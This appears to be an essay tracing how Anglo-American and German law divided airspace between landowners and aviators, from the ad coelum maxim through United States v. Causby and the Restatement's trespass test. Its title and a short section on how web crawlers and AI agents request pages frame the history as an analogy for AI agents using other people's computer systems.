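# How Property Law Re-divided Airspace, and What It Suggests for AI Agents Using Other People's Systems

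## Land ownership and the right to exclude before aircraft

Lawyers in England and America long described a landowner's rights as reaching from the soil up to the sky. Aircraft made that description unworkable, and in the twentieth century courts and legislatures left the low air to the landowner and opened the rest to public flight. Drones then reopened the question of who may use the air close to the ground. AI systems now raise a similar question about computers. Some programs copy other people's websites in bulk, others log in and buy things on somebody's behalf, and site owners sometimes object. In each case a new technology crosses a boundary that nobody had needed to define, and the question is who decides where it lies, and on what grounds.

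An oil company with a government license drilled three wells that slanted under the Oxted Estate in Surrey, in southern England, at depths of 800 feet and more. It did not ask permission from the landowner, Bocardo, which found out only in 2006. An expert witness in the UK Supreme Court's *Star Energy Weald Basin Limited and another v Bocardo SA* (2010) knew of no onshore oil company that had ever applied for permission to drill this way. The industry had assumed that land, for legal purposes, stopped somewhere higher up. The judges held that the surface owner owned the rock at that depth, because people could reach and work it, so somebody had to own it, and there was no other plausible candidate.

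### The basic terms

A property right is a right over a thing that holds against everyone, so if Ann owns a field, she may keep out people she has never met or made any agreement with. Trespass is entering another's land without permission, and a man who walks across Ann's field and leaves no mark has still trespassed. Nuisance is unreasonable interference with another's use of land, such as a neighbor's mill filling Ann's house with coal smoke, and courts judge it by its effects. Much of the later law of flight depends on the difference between these two wrongs. Abramovitch explains in *Maxim "Cujus Est Solum Ejus Usque Ad Coelum" as Applied in Aviation* that a trespass claim succeeds without proof of harm, while a nuisance claim needs a material loss of ordinary comfort.

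Two kinds of permission let people use land that its owner could otherwise keep them off. A license is consent that makes an entry lawful, and the owner can usually withdraw it. Ann's dinner guest has a license until she asks him to leave. An easement is a limited right to use another's land, such as a path across Ann's field to the road, and Ann cannot cancel it just because she has changed her mind. Courts hold the easement's user to its exact terms. In *Drewell v Towler*, an English case of 1832, a tenant claimed a right to hang washing lines across a neighboring yard whenever he pleased. He lost because the evidence showed only a right to dry his own family's linen.

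A taking is government seizure or use of private property, for which the US Constitution requires payment. The army takes Ann's field, for example, if it turns the field into a rifle range. It is harder to decide whether firing over land is a taking. In a 2023 paper for DronePrepared that argues for wide freedom to fly drones, Sara Baxenberg and Josh Turner describe a resort owner who sought payment because the government had built a gun battery nearby. The US Supreme Court refused in 1913, but added that it would be a taking if the government claimed a continuing right to fire across the land in peacetime and so deprived the owner of its profitable use.

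### Property rules and liability rules

A property rule protects the right to exclude more strongly than a liability rule does. Under a property rule, nobody may cross the land without the owner's consent, while a liability rule lets anyone cross but requires them to pay for any harm they cause.

Suppose a telephone company would gain $500 by running a wire over Ann's field, and the wire would cost Ann $100 in lost enjoyment of her land. Under a property rule, the company must buy her consent, and any price between $100 and $500 leaves both better off. If Ann holds out for $600, the company does not string the wire and a net gain of $400 is lost. Under a liability rule, the company can string the wire without her consent, and a court orders it to pay her $100. Ann cannot hold out, but she now depends on the court to estimate her loss correctly. If her loss is really $700 and she can prove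 only $100, the company still strings the wire, for a net loss of $200.

The number of owners also matters. A line over 1,000 such fields would be worth $500,000 and do $100,000 of harm, but under a property rule one stubborn owner on the route could block it. A balloon pilot who drifted over the same fields without harming them would need 1,000 consents under a property rule but would owe nothing under a liability rule.

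Real law mixes the two. Claeys, in *On the Use and Abuse of Overflight Column Doctrine*, gives the example of a building that extends a few square feet over a boundary. If the builder did this deliberately or carelessly, a court will order the encroaching part torn down whatever the expense. If he made an honest mistake and the land was unused, the landowner gets only money. Bocardo's victory was also mixed. It owned the rock, but a 1966 statute would have let the drillers obtain access by court order, so the judges assessed damages as if the state had compulsorily bought the right. Bocardo could not charge for value created by the drilling scheme.

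### From a marginal note to a maxim

The ad coelum maxim (*cuius est solum, eius est usque ad coelum*) is the old rule that whoever owns the soil also owns everything above it, up to the sky. Gatty (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Rights Over Airspace and Subsoil*, calls it "legal legend", and it has less historical authority than the Latin suggests.

The maxim comes from a medieval remark on a Roman legal text, not from Roman law itself. The text is a passage by the jurist Paulus in the Digest, a compilation of Roman legal writing, on neighbors' rights over each other's buildings. Paulus wrote that a public road between two houses rules out a right to project a roof across it, because the sky above the road ought to be free. A medieval annotator added that the owner of the soil *ought to* own up to the sky. Accursius, a professor at Bologna, gathered thousands of such remarks into a standard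 commentary completed by 1250, and the maxim has been attributed to him since. The UK Supreme Court noted that the remark is unsigned and may be much older than Accursius.

It is uncertain how the maxim reached England. One account credits Accursius's son, whom King Edward I brought to England in 1274 and who lectured at Oxford. Abramovitch prefers a Jewish source. The Talmud discusses what a seller must write in a deed to pass title to a well, and gives the formula "from the depth of the earth to the height of the sky". A contract drawn up in Norwich in 1280, during Edward's reign, defines an owner's rights in those words. The first English law report to quote the maxim, *Bury v. Pope* in the 1580s, dates it to the same reign. The matching dates suggest a connection, but nobody has found the source that the reporter had in mind.

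*Bury v. Pope* was a dispute over daylight. A man built a house that blocked his neighbor's forty-year-old window, and the judges held that the neighbor had no claim. The maxim appears in a note at the end that the reporter may have added. In that setting it supported a landowner's freedom to build upward, not a right to exclude others.

Sir Edward Coke, the most influential English lawyer of his age, stated the maxim as settled law in his 1628 treatise and cited three medieval cases for it. The cases concerned young goshawks in the trees of a leased estate, the theft of title deeds, and herons nesting on land that the Bishop of London had let. The maxim appears in none of them. Abramovitch also blames Coke for changing the annotator's "ought to be" to "is", but the note in *Bury v. Pope* already had "is".

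William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* taught law to generations of Americans, followed Coke in 1766. He wrote that land includes everything under or over it, and so "no man may erect any building, or the like, to overhang another's land". Yet a few pages earlier he had listed air, light and water among the things that stay common to all and that a person holds only while using them. Schorr argues in *How Blackstone Became a Blackstonian* that the rest of the *Commentaries* likewise does not support Blackstone's best-known phrase, which describes property as "sole and despotic dominion".

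American judges adopted broader and narrower versions of the idea. In *Thurston v. Hancock* (1815), the Massachusetts court gave the owner the space above the soil "to any extent he may choose to occupy it", which tied the right to the owner's use of that space. In *Winton v. Cornish* (1832), the Ohio Supreme Court gave the owner "everything above to the heavens".

### What the early cases decided

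Most of the disputes behind these phrases were about things that extended over a neighbor's land. In 1597 and 1610 English judges treated overhanging buildings as nuisances; in the first case, the building also poured rainwater onto the neighbor's land. In 1874 a horse put its head over a fence and bit the horse next door, and the court called this a trespass, though a very small one. American courts heard similar complaints about eaves, cornices and tree branches.

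Courts stated the maxim most broadly in cases about wires. In an 1884 English case, one judge said he had no doubt that a landowner could cut down a wire at any height. The leading American decision is the New York Court of Appeals' *Butler v. Frontier Telephone Co* (1906). A telephone company had strung a single wire across Butler's lot without touching the soil, and Butler sued in ejectment, the action by which an owner recovers possession of land. The company took the wire down soon after he sued, and the New York Appellate Division (1905) remarked that practically nothing but the legal costs remained at stake. The company admitted that Butler had some remedy but denied that anyone could be dispossessed of empty air.

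Butler won. The judges saw no difference in principle between a wire and a cable, a beam, or a bridge with a house on it. In their view, the space above land is land, and the law treats it "as if it were a solid". In 1863 a New York court had ruled the other way on overhanging eaves, reasoning that a sheriff cannot hand anyone a piece of air. The *Butler* judges answered that the sheriff need only remove the obstruction. Their rule, though, covered "physical, exclusive and permanent occupation", and they warned that the maxim "may not be taken too literally". They also had a practical reason to care about a harmless wire, since courts elsewhere had pointed out that a projection left in place long enough can create a legal right to keep it there. Under a New York statute passed since then, no lapse of time creates a right to keep a wire over another person's land.

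Courts treated things that merely passed through the air above land differently. In *Pickering v Rudd* (1815), a London barber had fixed a signboard to his house that jutted a few inches over the next garden, and had cut back the neighbor's creeper. Lord Ellenborough, the chief justice, did not think the overhang was a trespass. If it were, he said, a balloonist would be liable to the occupier of every field he floated over. A neighbor could sue if the board caused actual damage. The verdict in this case depended on whether the barber had cut away too much of the plant, so the balloon was only an illustration. Fifty years later another judge, Lord Blackburn, wrote that he saw the good sense of the remark but not the legal reason for it. A closer test came in 1887, when volunteer riflemen fired bullets across a farm about 75 feet up. The judge found no trespass in the strict sense, though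 he let the farmer sue over the danger, and he did find trespass where fragments fell on the soil.

A dispute over a balloon landing reached the New York courts in 1822. *Guille v. Swan*, Whitney's case brief for an economics course, sets out the facts. Guille came down in Swan's garden, hanging out of the car and calling for help, and the balloon dragged about thirty feet through the potatoes and radishes. More than two hundred people broke through the fences after him. The balloon did about $15 of damage, and the crowd brought the total to $90. The court made Guille pay all of it because a balloonist who cannot steer should foresee both a rough landing and a crowd. It also said that going up in a balloon was not unlawful, and Swan claimed nothing for the flight itself.

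The maxim's wording was much broader than the actual rulings. Judges spoke of ownership up to the heavens, but their cases concerned eaves, wires and a signboard, nearly all within the height of a building. Lord Wilberforce, reviewing these cases in 1974, found no authoritative ruling that land means the whole column of space, and thought the maxim mainly useful for avoiding analysis. Historians still disagree about how seriously lawyers took it. Stuart Banner holds that by the late nineteenth century judges applied it by reflex to almost any intrusion. Claeys calls it a fable that the airplane shattered a rigid rule, and cites a Pennsylvania smoke case of 1867 in which the judge recited the maxim and then gave the owner only as much air as health, comfort and safety required. Claeys's account fits the results of the cases better. But no American court had yet ruled on harmless flight high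 overhead, and a lawyer advising an early pilot could not have ignored *Butler*. The US Supreme Court finally rejected the literal maxim in *United States v. Causby* in 1946.

Germany's Civil Code took effect in 1900, before there were airplanes. It extends ownership of land to the space above the surface, but the owner cannot forbid interference so high up that he has no interest in excluding it.

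### What happens when a program asks for a web page

A website is stored on a server, a computer that runs continuously and answers messages from other computers. When someone types an address into a browser, the browser sends the server a message asking for the page. The message includes a return address and a label naming the software that sent it. It may also include a cookie, a small token that the site issued earlier, such as when the user logged in. Software on the server checks the request against any rules the owner has set, then sends back the page, a login form or an error code that means refusal. The browser displays the page and sends further requests for its pictures. This takes about a second and uses a little of the server's processing time and network capacity.

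A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically and in bulk. It requests a page, saves it, collects its links and requests those pages in turn, and it can do this thousands of times a minute. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as clicking, filling in forms or buying. Software shows the model the page as text or a screenshot, the model picks the next action, and the software performs it, often through an ordinary browser. If the user has logged in, the agent's requests carry the user's cookie.

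The server may be unable to tell these visitors apart, because the sender's software sets the label and a crawler can use the label of a common browser. Unless the owner has set up a password, a block on certain IP addresses or some other check, the server sends the page to anyone who requests it.

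## The public right to fly over private land

A pilot flying cross-country in 1920 passed over hundreds of properties and could not have asked every owner for permission. Germany's Civil Code already accommodated such flights, because it lets landowners exclude others only up to the height where they have an interest in doing so. The code sets no fixed height, so a judge has to look at the land in question. The owner of a cow pasture might have to tolerate a flight that the owner of a tall radio mast could stop. Britain and the United States opened the upper air to aircraft by statute after the First World War. American judges then had to work out how much of the landowner's title remained, and in the 1930s they gave several incompatible answers.

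### Sovereignty and ownership

Cooper's *Roman Law and the Maxim Cujus Est Solum in International Air Law* traces the primary rule of international air law to the Paris Convention of 1919, whose members recognized every state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the air space above its territory". Sovereignty is the power to make and enforce law in a place, while ownership is a right to use a thing and keep others away from it. A state has sovereignty over Ann's field and can forbid her to burn rubbish there, but it cannot graze its cattle there, because she owns the field. Likewise, a state can close its sky to foreign bombers or require every pilot to hold a license, whoever owns the air.

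Sovereignty therefore did not determine whether a pilot was trespassing. A state could leave all its air to landowners, open all of it to the public, or divide it between them. In *Swetland v. Curtiss Airports Corporation* (1930), the federal district court for the Northern District of Ohio upheld a minimum flying height without deciding whether Ohio owned the air.

### Britain's Air Navigation Act 1920

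Section 9 of the British Act barred landowners and anyone else from suing for trespass or nuisance "by reason only of the flight" of an aircraft at a reasonable height, or over the ordinary incidents of such a flight. It did not say who owned the air. Whether a height was reasonable depended on the wind, the weather and all the other circumstances. The flyer kept this protection only while he obeyed the Act, the orders under it and the Paris Convention.

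Section 9 also gave people on the ground a new claim against an aircraft's owner for material loss or damage caused by the aircraft or something falling from it. They could recover without proving that anyone had been careless, unless their own negligence had contributed. The Civil Aviation Act 1982 keeps these rules in nearly the same words.

McNair's textbook on air law called the section "a compromise or bargain" under which there was no liability for a merely technical wrong but absolute liability for real injury. In the High Court of Justice's *Leonard James Glen & Others v Korean Airlines Company Limited* (2003), people living near Hatfield Forest claimed for psychiatric injury from witnessing one of the airline's Boeing 747s crash there two minutes after leaving Stansted Airport. The airline argued that Parliament had struck a deal between landowners and carriers in 1920, and that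 judges could not add a kind of injury that nobody had in mind then.

Mr Justice Simon disagreed. Ministers, including Winston Churchill, had told Parliament that they were reconciling landowners' rights with the practical needs of aviation, but the judge noted that much legislation reconciles competing interests without becoming a contract. He held that "loss or damage" in the modern Act includes psychiatric injury. "Bargain" is still a fair word for what each side gained and lost, provided it doesn't imply that the terms are fixed.

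Landowners mainly lost the right to sue over the ordinary noise of flights at a reasonable height, however irritating. They can still claim for physical harm, even if it builds up slowly. In a 1981 Scottish case, the owner of Gogar Castle blamed passing aircraft for damage to the building, and the judge refused to limit the statutory claim to single incidents.

### The right of flight in American states

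American states had no common rule, so the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for states to enact, produced a Uniform State Law for Aeronautics in 1922. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Aeronautics*, approved in February 1923, shows how the uniform law worked. It declares that the state has sovereignty over the air, except where it has granted that sovereignty to the United States, and that landowners own the air above their land, "subject to the right of flight".

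This law permits flight unless the aircraft is so low that it interferes with "the then existing use" of the land or the space over it, or flies in a way that is imminently dangerous to people or property below. Landing on someone else's land without consent is unlawful. A pilot may make a forced landing, but has to pay for any damage.

The words "then existing" limit the owner's protection to uses under way at the time of the flight. If Ann leaves her field empty, a plane can lawfully cross it at 80 feet, as long as it endangers nobody. Once she builds a 90-foot silo, a pilot who keeps to the old route is interfering with her use. But she has to prove interference, and a plan to build a silo next year is not an existing use.

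Simoneau's *Airspace Ownership Controversies in the United States* (2023) reports that 12 states had adopted the uniform law by 1930 and that 23 had enacted its airspace provisions by 1944. Hawaii's *Uniform Aeronautics Act (Modified)* still has sections on sovereignty, ownership and the lawfulness of flight. Massachusetts instead set minimum altitudes. Its 1922 statute required pilots to stay 3,000 feet above thickly settled districts and 500 feet above any building or person, except when taking off or landing.

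### Federal heights

In the Air Commerce Act of 1926, Congress opened navigable airspace to "a public right of freedom of interstate and foreign air navigation". It defined that airspace as the air above the minimum safe altitudes that the Secretary of Commerce prescribed. The Secretary set the minimum at 1,000 feet over the congested parts of cities and towns, or higher if a pilot needed more height to make a safe emergency landing. Elsewhere the minimum was 500 feet, except for industrial flying that had to be done lower.

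When an official set a minimum flight altitude with engine failure in mind, he thus also set the lower limit of the public's right to fly. Raising the minimum for safety reduced the airspace open to the public, while lowering it allowed planes closer to landowners' roofs. According to Simoneau, the aviation lawyer Rhyne objected in 1944 that statutory altitudes were safety rules and had nothing to do with property.

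The scheme had a gap for take-off and landing. The height rules did not apply to a pilot using an airfield, so the government could not punish him for crossing the neighboring farm at 100 feet. But the Act defined navigable airspace only by the minimum heights, so Congress had not opened the lower air he was using. In 1958, Congress added the air needed for take-off and landing to the definition.

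The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved the job of setting minimum flight heights to a new agency, the Civil Aeronautics Authority. It also recognized every citizen's right of transit in air commerce through the navigable airspace. By the mid-1940s the minimum for airlines was 500 feet by day and 1,000 feet by night. Other aircraft had minimums between 300 and 1,000 feet, depending on the type of plane and terrain.

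### What flyers owed in return

Only flyers who followed the rules had the public right. Federal and state officials inspected and registered aircraft and licensed pilots, and a pilot who broke the traffic rules could lose his license. Ohio's 1929 statute applied the federal requirements to flights that never left the state. Anyone who flew there without a federal license, or in an unregistered aircraft, risked a $500 fine and ninety days in jail. Registration also helped people on the ground, since a farmer who had seen only the number on a wing could find out whom to sue.

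The uniform state law went further and made the aircraft's owner absolutely liable for injury to people or property below, "whether such owner was negligent or not", unless the victim's own negligence had contributed. Anyone leasing the aircraft was also liable, but a pilot who neither owned nor leased it was liable only for his own negligence. The victim also received a lien on the aircraft, which is a claim against it as security for the debt.

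Suppose a metal panel falls off a plane and does $300 of damage to a barn roof. Under ordinary negligence law, the farmer would have to show that somebody had failed to fasten or inspect the panel, and the airline would hold the evidence. Under the uniform law, he would have to prove only that the panel fell from that plane and that the repair cost $300. This is a nearly pure liability rule. The federal acts contained no such rule and left damage on the ground to state law.

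The North Dakota Legislative Assembly also made some conduct criminal. Stunt flying over a crowd could bring a year in prison, and so could dropping anything over a crowd except loose water or loose sand ballast. Shooting at birds from the air could bring thirty days.

### Four theories of the landowner's air

These statutes raised a constitutional problem, because if landowners owned the upper air, opening it to the public looked like a taking. The District Court recalled that lawyers at first expected flyers to need either each owner's consent or a compulsory purchase. Most lawyers soon came to think that legislatures could regulate the conflict instead. Courts still had to decide what the landowner had owned, and Rhyne counted five theories in their decisions.

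Massachusetts judges treated flight as a possible trespass that a statute could excuse. In *Harry Worcester Smith & another vs. New England Aircraft Company, Incorporated* (1930), the owners of a 270-acre country estate sued over planes from the airfield next door. They claimed the air they might one day use, rather than relying on the ad coelum maxim, and pointed out that the Eiffel Tower was already 1,000 feet high. Chief Justice Rugg assumed that they owned the air to all reasonable heights, but held that flight above 500 feet was lawful because legislatures may limit private rights for the public's welfare. As precedents, he cited rules that made Massachusetts landowners put up with railroad smoke and factory bells and let strangers cross their land to fish in large ponds, though he admitted that none was exactly on point.

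But he held that planes trespassed when they crossed the estate's woods at 100 feet on their way in and out of the airfield, because trees and buildings often reach that height. The exception for take-off and landing protected pilots from prosecution but did not reduce landowners' rights. Still, the court refused to order the flights to stop, because they had done no damage and the land beneath them was only brush and woodland. In *Mary C. Burnham & others vs. Beverly Airways, Inc* (1942), planes flew below the state minimum altitude over a house and cultivated grounds. The same court found that these flights were not a nuisance but banned them as trespasses, except in emergencies.

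Other judges divided the air into zones. The Swetlands had a country estate outside Cleveland, and in 1929 a company bought 272 acres across the road for an airport and flying school. The trial judge visited airports, watched planes pass at different heights, and decided that the Swetlands could effectively possess the air up to 500 feet. He banned flights below that height over their land but let the airport open.

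The Sixth Circuit's *Swetland v. Curtiss Airports Corporation* (1932) replaced this fixed line with one that depends on the facts of each case, and the federal 500-foot rule does not settle it. The owner has a prior claim to the lower air that he may reasonably expect to occupy. Above that, he can complain only of a nuisance. The judges found that the flights had not entered the lower air that the Swetlands could claim, so the trespass claim failed. But they held that the airport itself was a nuisance and forbade its operation on that site. They expected noise, bright lights and student pilots making twenty take-offs and landings an hour, and the evidence showed that the estate had already lost about $65,000 in value.

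Judge Hickenlooper agreed with the result but saw a flaw in the reasoning. The majority seemed to allow that many flights could together be a trespass even if no single flight was one. He wrote that if the flights together are a trespass, each flight must be one too. He is right if trespass means the same thing in the air as on the ground, where one footstep is enough. But the majority was describing something closer to an easement, a regular flight path that the landowner has to tolerate.

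Two courts tied ownership of airspace to possession or use. One was the Supreme Court of Georgia, in *Thrasher v. City of Atlanta* (1934). Georgia's legal code stated that a landowner's right extends upward indefinitely, but the court interpreted those words in light of the old cases, which all concerned space close to the ground. It said that title could hardly extend above the height that people might reasonably occupy, and that a pilot above that height was in "a sort of 'no man's land'". The landowner could still sue for nuisance over a flight at any height. Chief Justice Russell agreed with the outcome but insisted that the owner's title had no upper limit, so an aviation company would have to pay for a route.

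Simoneau overstates *Thrasher* by describing it as a ruling that low flights were not trespasses. Thrasher had complained of planes "lower than 500 feet". The judges took that to mean slightly lower, and found that he had not described any harm from the flights. They left open whether a plane at treetop or rooftop level would be trespassing, and they let him go to trial over the dust that blew from the airfield into his house.

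The Ninth Circuit's *Hinman v. Pacific Air Transport* (1936) went much further. The Hinmans owned 72½ acres in Burbank, California, and claimed at least the first 150 feet of air above it as space they might expect to use. They alleged that two airlines regularly flew over at under 100 feet, on paths whose lower edge came within five feet of the ground. The court said that the ad coelum maxim "never was the law". An owner has the air he uses "only so long as he uses it", and the Hinmans were not using theirs. This rule does little harm to a landowner who never meant to build. It is worse for someone saving a plot for a warehouse, because she cannot stop the flights until she has paid for a building that nobody may want to work in.

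Sir John Salmond, whose textbook the District Court quoted, would have dropped aerial trespass altogether. He held that there is no trespass without physical contact with the land or something attached to it, and that entering the air is wrong only when it causes harm, danger or inconvenience. Otherwise, he argued, it would be unlawful to fly a kite or send a carrier pigeon over a neighbor's garden. No court in the four leading American cases made nuisance the only remedy at every height. The Sixth Circuit made it the only remedy in the upper air, and Hickenlooper would have decided the whole case as one of nuisance. Salmond's rule is weaker near the ground, because an owner could not have a harmless telephone wire like the one in *Butler* removed until it got in her way.

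### Two flights over one field

Ann's field is open pasture outside any town. One plane crosses it at 600 feet, and another crosses at 100 feet on its way to land at a nearby airstrip. Each passes once and disturbs nobody.

| Rule | At 600 feet | At 100 feet |
|---|---|---|
| German Civil Code | Ann cannot forbid it unless she has an interest in that air | She can forbid it if she has an interest in keeping that air clear |
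| Britain's 1920 Act | No claim | No claim if the height was reasonable for a landing |
| Uniform state law | Lawful | Lawful, since it neither disturbs an existing use nor creates imminent danger |
| *Smith v. New England Aircraft* | Lawful under the height rules | Trespass, but with nominal damages and probably no ban |
| Sixth Circuit | No trespass | Depends on whether Ann can expect to use that air, and perhaps on how often planes come |
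| Supreme Court of Georgia | No trespass | Left open; a trespass if the plane is within the air that she could possess |
| Ninth Circuit | No trespass | No trespass, since she is not using that air |
| Salmond's nuisance rule | No claim | No claim |

Every rule lets the higher plane pass, but they differ on the lower one. If a plane landed every three minutes and Ann's cows stopped giving milk, she could sue under almost any of the American rules, though in Britain she would have to show that the planes were unreasonably low or had caused material damage.

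Ann could also put up a 700-foot mast, and pilots would have to fly around it. Chief Justice Rugg noted that the aircraft statutes of the time set minimum heights for pilots but no maximum for buildings. The public's right to fly through empty air did not include a right to keep it empty. How low the public could fly remained unsettled. The US Supreme Court declined to hear *Hinman* and did not address low flight over private land until *Causby* in 1946.

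## What landowners kept: the air they use

Thomas and Tinie Causby bought 2.8 acres outside Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1934 and raised chickens there. The land was a strip 100 feet wide and 1,200 feet long, in line with an airport runway that ended 2,220 feet from their barn. For eight years, private planes flew over the farm and disturbed them only somewhat. In 1942 the federal government leased use of the airport for military aircraft, and four-engine bombers began to pass over it day and night.

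The approved landing path dropped one foot for every 30 feet of distance and crossed the farm at 83 feet. A plane on that path cleared the house by 67 feet, the barn by 63 and the tallest tree by 18. Pilots chose a runway according to the wind, and they used this one for only about 4% of take-offs and 7% of landings. Even so, many planes came over, blowing old leaves off the trees and lighting up the farm at night. Terrified chickens flew into the walls, and as many as ten died in a day. The Causbys lost about 150 birds, gave up the chicken business and often could not sleep.

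They could have sued a private airline for trespass or nuisance, but the government was immune from most such suits. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How Much of the Sky Overhead Do You Own?*, their lawyer, William Comer, got around this by arguing that the flights were a taking. The Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the government, agreed. It awarded $2,000 for an easement over the farm and for the property destroyed, and the government appealed.

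### The reasoning in *Causby*

In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the government argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that planes on an approved landing path were using airspace that Congress had opened to everyone. It added that the Causbys did not own air they had never built in, and that they had suffered only the side effects of lawful flying.

Justice William O. Douglas began by rejecting the ad coelum maxim, which he said "has no place in the modern world". He wrote that the air was a public highway, as Congress had declared. If landowners owned it without limit, every transcontinental flight would expose the operator to countless trespass suits.

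But the government's lawyers had conceded at oral argument that flights that made the farm uninhabitable would be a taking. Douglas reasoned from that concession that owners who cannot use their land for anything have lost as much as if the government had seized the surface, even if no plane touches the ground. A smaller loss differs only in amount. If low flights left a factory site fit only for grazing, the owner would still have lost the difference in value.

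Douglas then turned to the statute, under which navigable airspace began at the minimum safe altitudes, the lowest of which was 300 feet. He reasoned that the 83-foot path was for landing and did not change that minimum. He added that if landing paths counted as navigable airspace, the government could make land uninhabitable without paying, which it had conceded it could not do. This last argument is weak because Congress can open air to planes without ending the landowner's right to payment, as the Court held sixteen years later.

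The landowner kept the immediate reaches, the low air next to the land. Douglas said that an owner must have exclusive control of this air, because otherwise nobody could put up a building, plant a tree or run a fence. He wrote that the owner has at least as much space as he "can occupy or use in connection with the land", even if he has built nothing there. He cited *Hinman* for this, although in that case the Ninth Circuit had limited owners to air they were actually using. He also compared the flights to an elevated railway. He had no doubt that if the government had built one across the farm at 83 feet, it would have taken part of the Causbys' property, even with no supports on their land.

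Douglas concluded that flights over private land become a taking only when they are low and frequent enough to interfere directly and immediately with the owner's use of it. The flights over the Causbys' land met that test. Douglas declined to say how high the immediate reaches extend.

The justices voted 5 to 2. According to Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*, Reed, Frankfurter, Murphy and Rutledge joined Douglas, Burton joined Hugo Black's dissent, and Jackson took no part.

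### Black's case for leaving it to Congress

Black thought the Causbys had at most an ordinary claim for nuisance or negligence, which Congress had not allowed people to bring in the Court of Claims. He reasoned that if merely flying over a farm was not a taking, then the noise and glare must have been what took the property. But nobody, he argued, would say that noisy cars take the houses along a highway, or that a city's elevated trains take the homes of the people they keep awake.

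Black also disputed the reading of the statute. He thought it made little sense for Congress to tell officials to set safe heights for cross-country flight but leave the more dangerous landings unregulated. He probably had the better argument about what Congress meant in 1926, since a House report on that year's Act stated that the minimum heights were expected to "coincide with the surface of the land or water at airports".

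His larger worry was that Congress cannot repeal a constitutional right. He expected planes to grow louder and more numerous, and he thought experts might devise better remedies than paying each owner. Courts, he wrote, "do not possess the techniques or the personnel" for such problems. The majority still left Congress free to set flight paths and noise limits, but Congress could no longer make landowners bear the cost of the lowest flights over their land.

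### What the government had bought

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the flights had taken an easement over the Causbys' land, but it reversed the judgment in their favor because the Court of Claims had not found how high or how often the planes could fly, what types were covered, or whether the easement was permanent. The government would own the easement, so the findings had to describe it. The lower court had called it permanent in its opinion because the government "no doubt intended" to keep using the airport, but Douglas thought that sounded like conjecture.

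In *Causby v. United States* (1948), the U.S. Court of Claims held that the government had taken the right to fly between 83 and 365 feet above the Causbys' farm. The landing path was 83 feet up. To get 365, the judges added 65 feet for the Causbys' tree to the 300-foot minimum altitude for the least restricted planes.

The government owed nothing for flights above 365 feet, even though they would in effect stop the Causbys from building a skyscraper. The judges saw only the remotest chance that anyone would build one on a chicken farm outside Greensboro, and said that land where a tall building was a real possibility would present a different problem. So compensation depended on what people might plausibly do with the land.

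By then the government had abandoned the easement. The Causbys received $1,435, plus 4% annual interest from June 1942. According to Smithsonian magazine, $1,060 of the $1,435 was for the land and $375 was for the chickens. The judges awarded compensation for the chickens because their deaths were the natural result of the government's deliberate action.

Douglas had referred to "exclusive control", which sounds like a property rule, but the Causbys' remedy followed a liability rule, since they could not stop the bombers and a court set their compensation.

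### Who pays for flights into a public airport

The government itself flew the planes over the Causbys' farm. At most airports, though, airlines own the planes, a local authority owns the runway, and federal officials control the traffic. In *Griggs v. Allegheny County* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide which of them owed the landowner compensation.

Griggs lived 3,250 feet from the end of a runway at the Greater Pittsburgh Airport, which the county owned. By the Court's figures, the approach path cleared his chimney by 11.36 feet. Planes taking off passed 30 to 300 feet above the house, often minutes apart, and sounded like a riveting machine. Plaster fell from the ceilings. The family tried ear plugs and sleeping pills, and a spokesman for the pilots admitted that after an engine failure a plane would have no choice but to crash into the house. They moved out, and a local board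 set the compensation at $12,690.

Every flight had been lawful. The planes were also within navigable airspace, where the public had a right to fly, because Congress had widened it in 1958. The Court, in another opinion by Justice Douglas, still found a taking and required payment to the landowner, because people cannot use land without some of the air above it.

Pennsylvania's highest court had held that the county was not liable even if there was a taking. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because the county had decided to build the airport and had chosen its site and the direction of its runways, although federal officials had to approve the plan. Douglas compared the county to one that builds a bridge and must also acquire land for the approaches. Allegheny County had acquired some private property for its airport, he wrote, but "it did not acquire enough".

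Black dissented again, joined by Frankfurter, who had been in the majority in 1946. Black now accepted that such flights were a taking under *Causby*, but argued that the United States had done the taking because Congress had opened the air and federal controllers directed every landing. He thought it unfair to make one county pay for a national transportation system.

Part of the majority's answer to the unfairness was that federal grants covered 50% to 75% of an airport's allowable costs, which by law included easements in airspace. Black replied that the law meant easements for keeping trees and towers out of the way. Whoever was right, there is a practical reason to charge the county. It picks the site, and having to pay for the air over nearby houses gives it a reason to choose a site with fewer of them.

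### The Restatement's two-part test

Takings law covers only governments. To decide when a private pilot is trespassing, many courts used the definition in the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law on civil wrongs by a lawyers' group called the American Law Institute. Under section 159(2) of its 1965 edition, flying over someone's land is a trespass only if the aircraft both enters the immediate reaches of the airspace next to the land and interferes substantially with the owner's use and enjoyment of the land.

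A flight must therefore be both low and disruptive to be a trespass. A harmless flight across Ann's field at 50 feet is not a trespass, though a harmless walk across it is. A flight at 5,000 feet that ruins an outdoor concert is not a trespass either, because it is outside the immediate reaches.

An earlier draft, quoted in the 1964 Texas case *Schronk v. Gilliam*, required the flight to interfere "unreasonably". Under that word, a judge would weigh the flight's usefulness against the harm, as in a nuisance case. Under "substantially", the judge focuses on the size of the harm, so a useful flight can still be a trespass.

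The 10th Circuit's *Pueblo of Sandia v. Smith* (1974) shows how much the second condition matters. A small private airport in New Mexico had a runway that ended at the boundary of the Pueblo's land. On one day in June 1973 an engineer watched 68 planes, and 41 of them crossed the boundary at 150 feet or less. The Pueblo asked for damages, an order against the flights or a forced purchase of an easement. An appraiser said that the flights had lowered the land's value for commercial development.

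The Pueblo lost without a trial. Its nearest improvement was 3.4 miles from the boundary, and the judges held that a landowner must show interference with an actual use, not a possible future one. The airport had said planes would fly higher if the Pueblo put the land to use.

This fits awkwardly with *Causby*, where Douglas said that an owner need not occupy the air to own it. The two can be reconciled because the Causbys were using the ground, though they had built nothing at 83 feet. But the result for the owner of vacant land is much the same as in *Hinman*. The planes can make the land harder to sell, and the owner cannot complain until somebody builds on it.

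States may give landowners more protection. *Peterson v. United States*, a 1982 federal decision applying North Dakota law, treated B-52 flights between 75 and 400 feet as trespasses. *Aerial Trespass and the Fourth Amendment*, a *Michigan Law Review* note, points out that the state had no explicit requirement that a flight enter the immediate reaches of the land.

### Planes that pass beside the property

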